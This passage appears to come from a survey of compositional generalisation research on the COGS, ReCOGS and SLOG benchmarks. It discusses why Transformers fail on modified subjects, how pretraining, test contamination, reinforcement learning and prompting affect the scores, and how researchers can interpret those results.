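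The program scores 100% on 20 of the 21 cases, including nesting up to depth 12. On modified subjects it scores 92.2%, while trained Transformers average 19.7%. The trained models therefore score low because they fail to learn a solution that their architecture can implement. Bruns also needed the rule about prepositions to handle some of the training sentences, so the training data provide some incentive to learn it.

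The program never groups words into a tree of phrases. A very high score on COGS would therefore not prove that a model represents sentences hierarchically, although many researchers have treated the structural cases as a test of that. The program handles sentences only up to a fixed length, and Bruns gave it the parts of speech. A network would have to learn these, and in the lexical cases it would have to do so from very few examples.

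Extra layers do not seem to help a network learn such a solution. Bruns trained Transformers with three and four layers, which scored 16.2% and 19.3% on modified subjects, no better than the usual two-layer model. Petty and colleagues' models, which had up to 32 layers according to Bruns, did not solve the structural cases either.

Bruns also added training sentences like "Emma gave a cat on a mat a fish", where the modifier separates the verb from one of its objects. The Transformer's accuracy on modified subjects was 22%, not significantly different from before. Training on modifiers in one more position was evidently not enough for it to extend them to subjects.

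### What trained Transformers contain

A trained network may contain useful information that does not affect its output. To look for such information, Yao and Koller kept BART's encoder fixed and trained a small classifier to predict semantic roles from its representations. The classifier found every role in 82% of sentences with modified subjects and over 90% of those with deeper nesting when its training data included 60% of the generalisation set. With random vectors in place of BART's representations, the figure for modified subjects was only 25%.

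Yao and Koller take this as evidence that the decoder is at fault, but another of their results complicates that explanation. When they trained the classifier only on the original training data, it scored 0% on modified subjects, so a model much simpler than the decoder fails in the same way. The encoder may represent the roles in a form that does not carry over from familiar structures to new ones. BART still scored 0% on modified subjects even when given the correct syntax tree as input.

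Kumon and Yanaka trained masks to switch off parts of Transformers, and the subnetworks that remained generalised better than the whole models. In semantic parsing, the subnetworks scored 91% on modified indirect objects but only 12% on modified subjects. In translation, they scored 57% on modified subjects, so the task affects how well the subnetworks found this way generalise.

Kumon and Yanaka then tested how these subnetworks reached their answers by erasing information about phrase boundaries from the internal representations and measuring accuracy again. They reasoned that a model that builds meanings from phrases should fail completely once it can no longer tell where the relevant phrases begin and end.

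For indirect objects, erasing all information about phrase boundaries brought accuracy close to zero. Erasing only the boundaries of modified indirect objects reduced accuracy much less, so the subnetwork must have had another method of getting these sentences right. In translation, it had learned this method by about the 200th pass through the training data. Its reliance on phrase structure grew more gradually, which suggests that some of the late improvement was compositional.

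The problem with subjects appears to be different. Erasing the boundaries of modified *direct* objects considerably improved accuracy on subjects, especially in semantic parsing. The subnetwork seems to have tied modification so closely to direct objects that this interfered with applying it to subjects. Its few correct answers did depend on the subject's phrase structure.

The erasure method removes only information that a linear classifier can recover. It seems to have worked as intended, because afterwards such a classifier could recover almost nothing about syntax, while the network's information about individual word translations was nearly intact. The models were small, and Kumon and Yanaka do not assume that larger ones behave the same way.

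These results show that a Transformer can have part of a compositional solution without using it consistently. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* argues that researchers should not blame the architecture until they have found the same failure on several kinds of task or identified a defect in the architecture's inner workings.

### Does built-in grammar count?

A programmer could write the COGS grammar into a parser and score 100% without any training examples, but the parser would not have generalised. Wei (2026) extends this objection to the AM parser in *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization*. The AM parser's designers supply its operations, and its network learns where to use each one, whereas a Transformer has to learn both the operations and where to use them. On this view, the AM parser's higher score on SLOG (70.8%, against 40.6%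 for the Transformer) does not show that it is better at structural generalisation, because the two systems faced different learning tasks.

Wei also argues that a Transformer cannot learn the part that the AM parser's designers supplied. The argument concerns sentences that nest "both … and", "either … or" and "it is not the case that". Deciding whether such a sentence is true, at any depth, is as hard as any problem in NC¹, a class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. Kraus and colleagues showed that everything a standard Transformer can learn and extend to longer inputs is in TC⁰, a class that needs only circuits of constant depth. If TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, as computer scientists generally assume, no standard Transformer can learn to evaluate these sentences at every depth.

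This bound does not explain the failures on COGS. Models there only have to output a formula, not evaluate its truth, and COGS sentences contain none of the three constructions in the argument. The test also stops at depth 12, which Bruns's program can handle. Wei accepts that a function in TC⁰ can pass any finite test. Modified subjects are an even clearer exception because they are the hardest structural case for Transformers but need no more depth than the training sentences.

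The objection about built-in rules is stronger. Kim and Linzen wanted to know whether a network could generalise without provisions like the dedicated role nodes in Hadley and Hayward's network, and the AM parser's score does not settle that question. The score does show that once a system has general operations for combining meanings, a network can learn from simple sentences how to apply them to many new structures. This is useful to someone who wants an accurate parser, and it is not trivial, since the network still has to identify the right words to combine and often fails.

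How much credit the built-in rules deserve also depends on when their designers chose them. Apply and Modify predate COGS, and the AM parser uses the same two operations on ordinary English. The distance feature is more specific to the benchmark, because it helps the parser learn how COGS attaches prepositional phrases. Wei's July 2026 system goes further, with four grammatical types for the relative clauses and questions in SLOG and two more to resolve ambiguities in the dataset. Its 90.7% is therefore weaker evidence of how it would handle structures that Wei did not anticipate.

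## What COGS scores mean for pretrained language models

The designers of the AM parser chose the grammatical knowledge they gave it. Pretraining also gives a model knowledge that the COGS training set lacks, but nobody chooses that knowledge item by item or can easily list it. A model trained from scratch on COGS has seen "hedgehog" in only one sentence, as a subject, and has seen PP modifiers only on objects. T5 had already processed a trillion tokens of web text from the C4 collection. Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022) point out in *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models* that C4 almost certainly contains "hedgehog" as an object many times. It must also contain many subjects like "the cake on the table".

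T5 reached about 83% on the generalisation set in 2021, when Orhan (2021), in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, fine-tuned it on COGS. A year later Yao and Koller also got 83% with T5, and 79% with BART, but neither model got any modified subjects right. Kim and colleagues list results for several sizes of T5:

| Model | Lexical cases | Structural cases | Overall |
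|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base without pretraining | 51% | 0% | 44% |
| T5-base | 96% | 5% | 83% |
| T5-large | 97% | 0% | 83% |
| T5-XL | 83% | 0.1% | 71% |
| T5-XXL | 97% | 0.6% | 84% |

Pretraining raised T5-base's lexical score by 45 points and its structural score by 5. Orhan found that large models are hard to train from scratch on such a small dataset, which makes the lexical gain look larger than it should. A much smaller Transformer reaches 95% on the lexical cases without pretraining.

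### Replacing the tested words

To find out how much earlier exposure to the tested words had raised the lexical scores, Kim and colleagues replaced those words with new ones in both the sentences and the formulas. In one experiment, "hedgehog" became a made-up string such as "bahufowu", which T5 splits into several familiar fragments. They searched C4 to confirm that the strings did not appear there. In the other experiment, each tested word became a single new token whose embedding had not been pretrained.

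They fine-tuned T5-base for about 400 passes without early stopping. They also added, as a control, new sentences in which a replaced word keeps the role it had in training.

| Form of the tested words | Ordinary test set | Word in its training role | Lexical cases | Overall generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real words | 99.8% | 97% | 96% | 83% |
| Made-up strings (four sets) | 99.8% | 70–78% | 74–80% | 64–69% |
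| New tokens, random embeddings | 99.8% | 79% | 37% | 32% |
| New tokens, average of existing embeddings | 99.9% | 38% | 7% | 6% |
| New tokens, unused embeddings | 99.9% | 40% | 7% | 6% |

T5's accuracy on the ordinary test set stays at 99.8% or 99.9% while its generalisation score varies between 6% and 83%.

Kim and colleagues conclude that earlier work overestimated T5's generalisation by 14 to 19 points, based on the made-up strings, or by about 51 points, based on the new tokens. The control makes the smaller estimate harder to interpret. With made-up strings, T5 did about as well when a word changed role as when it kept its role, so its difficulty was apparently with the strange word itself, which it has to spell out in several pieces. The comparison is only approximate, because words like "shark", which appear in training only in isolation, have no earlier role in a sentence. The drop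 still shows that familiar words make the test easier, but it does not show that T5 had succeeded by remembering "hedgehog" as an object.

T5 did fail to generalise with new tokens, however. With random embeddings, it scored 79% on words in their training role but only 37% on the lexical cases. It had learned every exposure example perfectly, and about 97% of its outputs on the lexical cases contained a new token, so it was not simply avoiding these tokens.

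A likely reason is that pretraining adjusts a network to its existing embeddings, so it handles a new one poorly. In a network trained from scratch, every embedding starts out random, so a new token is at no disadvantage. When Kim and colleagues tested T5-small on the version with new tokens, it scored 75% without pretraining and 28% after pretraining on a trillion tokens. They call this inverse scaling, meaning that more training data makes the result worse. But the score did not fall steadily in between. It was 52% after 50 million tokens, 79% after 100 million and 72% after a billion. The case for inverse scaling therefore depends heavily on the fully pretrained model, which was also trained on a different corpus (C4 instead of Wikipedia).

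Sun and colleagues extended the word-replacement test in 2023. Pretrained models again lost a lot of accuracy, while models without pretraining did not. This could be because the pretrained models had benefited from prior exposure to the original words, or only because they handle unfamiliar words poorly.

Orhan's results suggest that pretraining does more than make models familiar with the tested words. Models pretrained only on languages other than English, or only on program code, would have seen little of the tested English vocabulary, but they also generalised better on COGS than models trained from scratch. Pretraining on protein sequences mostly made generalisation worse, so the benefit depends on the pretraining data.

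### Modified subjects: 0% on COGS, 76% on ReCOGS

Kim and colleagues could not control exposure to structures in the same way. To make the PP nesting case new for T5, for example, they would have had to remove every passage with three or more nested prepositional phrases from its pretraining data and retrain the model. But they noted that even without such a control, pretraining alone had not meaningfully improved performance on structural cases.

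In 2025 Jabbar and colleagues reported a large one. They fine-tuned T5-base on ReCOGS for four passes, and it got 76% of the modified subjects right. Yao and Koller had used T5-base too, so the size of the model does not explain why theirs scored zero. The dataset does differ:

| Accuracy on modified subjects | Small Transformer from scratch | Pretrained T5-base |
|---|---|---|
| COGS | 0% | 0% |
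| ReCOGS | Under 5% | 76% |

Neither pretraining nor ReCOGS achieves much alone, but together they solve most of the examples in this case. However, Jabbar and colleagues report a single figure, without the variation across seeds.

ReCOGS's more lenient scoring rule probably explains little of the difference. SLOG's scoring is similarly lenient, yet T5 scored only 0.8% on SLOG's sentences with modified subjects, according to the 2023 figures that Wei reproduces. LLaMA, a pretrained language model from Meta, scored 28.9% on the same sentences, so the choice of model matters.

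The training data are a more plausible cause. Given "The baby on a tray in the house screamed", Yao and Koller's T5 produced a formula in which the baby screams a tray. Every modifier in the COGS training set belongs to an object, and T5 followed that pattern even though "scream" takes no object. ReCOGS makes the pattern less reliable by adding preposed objects and random index numbers. A model trained from scratch has little to replace it with, whereas T5 was pretrained on ordinary English, where modified subjects are common.

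This explanation is a conjecture, because Jabbar and colleagues ran T5 only on ReCOGS. A good test would be to fine-tune T5 on the original COGS with only the preposed objects added.

The survey *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) argues that a model's success or failure on COGS may be an accident of how the dataset was built, and is therefore weak evidence of whether the model is systematic. T5's two scores support this argument, because its result on ReCOGS shows that its zero on COGS was not proof that pretrained sequence-to-sequence models cannot interpret modified subjects.

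An easy output format, by contrast, can overstate how well a model generalises. When Yao and Koller had T5 answer questions in English, such as what burned in "The cake on the plate burned", it scored 100% on modified subjects. But copying everything to the left of the verb is enough to answer these questions. They also wrote questions that require the model to work out the sentence's structure. In "Noah ate the cakes beside a plate that was cooked", for instance, the singular "was" means that the plate was cooked. On the two sets of such questions, T5 scored 16% and 22%, and BART scored 37% and 14%.

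Good pretrained representations are not sufficient either, since one of Wei's two BERT-based parsers got none of SLOG's modified subjects right.

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning normally rewards a model for predicting each token of the reference formula. In May 2026, Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, asked whether it would help to reward whole answers instead. They used two pretrained models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. After some ordinary fine-tuning, each model wrote eight formulas for every training sentence. With the binary reward, a formula earned 1 if it matched the reference exactly and 0 otherwise. The advantage of formula *i* is then

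A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ

where *r_i* is its reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards. Training makes formulas with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so. If two of the eight are right, for example, μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so each right formula has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. A composite reward also gave partial credit for the right words and the right overall pattern.

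| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | Binary reward | Composite reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.12% | 83.90% | 82.88% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.09% | 83.23% | 83.15% |

The scores are averages of three runs. Reinforcement learning did better for both models, but only by one to three points, and Fu and Liu don't report the spread between runs or the scores for each case. They list 3,000 test examples for COGS, which is the size of the ordinary test set, but scores so far below 100% suggest that the examples come from the generalisation set, which has 21,000.

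If their test has the usual mix of cases, a model could score 86% while getting every structural example wrong, and every score in the table is below that. The models with seven or eight billion weights did about as well overall as the small Transformer that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch, which scored 81%.

This method may also help little with modified subjects, because the training sentences contain none and so the model is never rewarded for interpreting one correctly. Fu and Liu's analysis of SCAN's length split suggests that reinforcement learning mainly changes which answer a model gives first. The binary reward raised first-attempt accuracy from 11.0% to 18.6%, but with ten attempts at each command, the models produced a correct answer 23.8% of the time with or without it.

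### Prompting and the public test set

The highest score for a prompted model is 99.2% on the generalisation set, which Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues (2022) report in *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models*, using GPT-3 without fine-tuning. Structural cases make up one seventh of the set, so the model must have scored at least 94% on them, even if it made no errors on the lexical cases (7 × 0.992 − 6 ≈ 0.94).

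Their method first uses a series of prompts to get the model to identify the clauses, noun phrases and verb phrases in a sentence. For nested "that" clauses, they repeat one prompt, which removes the outermost clause each time, until none is left. A program then picks one to three relevant examples from a pool of 89, which the researchers had selected by hand from the training set, and adds them to 28 fixed examples. Finally, the model translates simpler versions of the sentence and works up to the full one, with its earlier answers in the prompt.

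Twelve levels of nesting thus become a series of short, familiar steps. The whole procedure's result is impressive, but it does not show that GPT-3 would find the steps unaided. Like the designers of the AM parser, Drozdov and colleagues supplied part of the grammatical analysis. They also used the variable-free format and added any missing closing brackets before scoring. The format alone probably explains little of the structural score, since *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) cites earlier fine-tuned models that scored near 0% on the structural cases in the original format and about 10% in the variable-free one.

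There appear to be no published results for 2026 frontier models prompted on COGS, ReCOGS or SLOG. Wei's July 2026 SLOG comparison still uses 2023 scores for T5 and LLaMA to represent general-purpose language models. Those scores are poor evidence of what current models can do.

A new result could also be affected by contamination, where the test itself appears in a model's pretraining data. Kim and Linzen released COGS in October 2020, and Jabbar and colleagues consider T5 safe because its paper came out a year earlier. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 came out in 2024, so they and any later models may have been trained on the COGS data files, and also on research papers that print "The cake on the table burned" next to its formula and explain the intended rule.

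Contamination, where a model's pretraining data includes COGS answers, differs from the exposure that Kim and colleagues studied, where a model learns how English uses a word such as "hedgehog" from ordinary web pages. Fu and Liu's scores give no sign that their models had memorised the answers, since a model that had could easily exceed 86%. A score near 100% from a current model would be harder to interpret. Because a program generates the COGS sentences, researchers could produce new test sentences with made-up words and new role labels, then check whether the model scores as well on them. This would detect memorised answers, but not general familiarity with the task.

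### Does pretraining help the test or spoil it?

Jabbar and colleagues recommend using pretrained models. In their view, the COGS training set does not show whether subjects can have PP modifiers, but a model can learn from ordinary English that they can. The model still has to learn from COGS how to turn sentences into formulas, so they consider the test valid as long as the pretraining data contain no direct or indirect help with that step. They argue that pretraining would even make the test more informative, because a model that has already learned the syntax could fail only at mapping sentences to their meanings.

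Kim and colleagues argue that pretraining removes the gap between training and test that COGS depends on. The benchmark can't test whether a model can interpret a new combination if the model has already seen that combination, even in plain text without a formula. They compare this to the wug test, in which a child is told that a made-up creature is a "wug" and asked what two of them are called. If the creature were a slug, the right answer wouldn't show that the child can form plurals, because the child might remember the word "slugs". Wu and colleagues trained all their models from scratch for the same reason.

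The two sides want to measure different things. Kim and colleagues are right about using COGS to find out what a network can infer from limited evidence, because researchers have to control that evidence. But someone choosing a parser for English has no reason to prefer one with no prior exposure to English, so a pretrained model is the natural candidate, and testing it on made-up words is a reasonable check on its lexical scores.

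T5's 76% on modified subjects in ReCOGS is weak evidence that it can generalise to a new structure, because it can draw on modified subjects it saw in pretraining. Its zero on modified subjects in COGS is in one way more informative, because a lack of such examples in English cannot explain it. Pretraining on English sentences with modified subjects was not enough for T5 to use the structure in a new task when every fine-tuning example pointed to a narrower rule.

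Jabbar and colleagues also suggest pretraining on realistic samples of language, as in the BabyLM challenge, where researchers train models on roughly as much text as a child might encounter. This could satisfy both sides, because a corpus of that size should be small enough to search, so researchers could remove the modified subjects and leave the rest of English in place.
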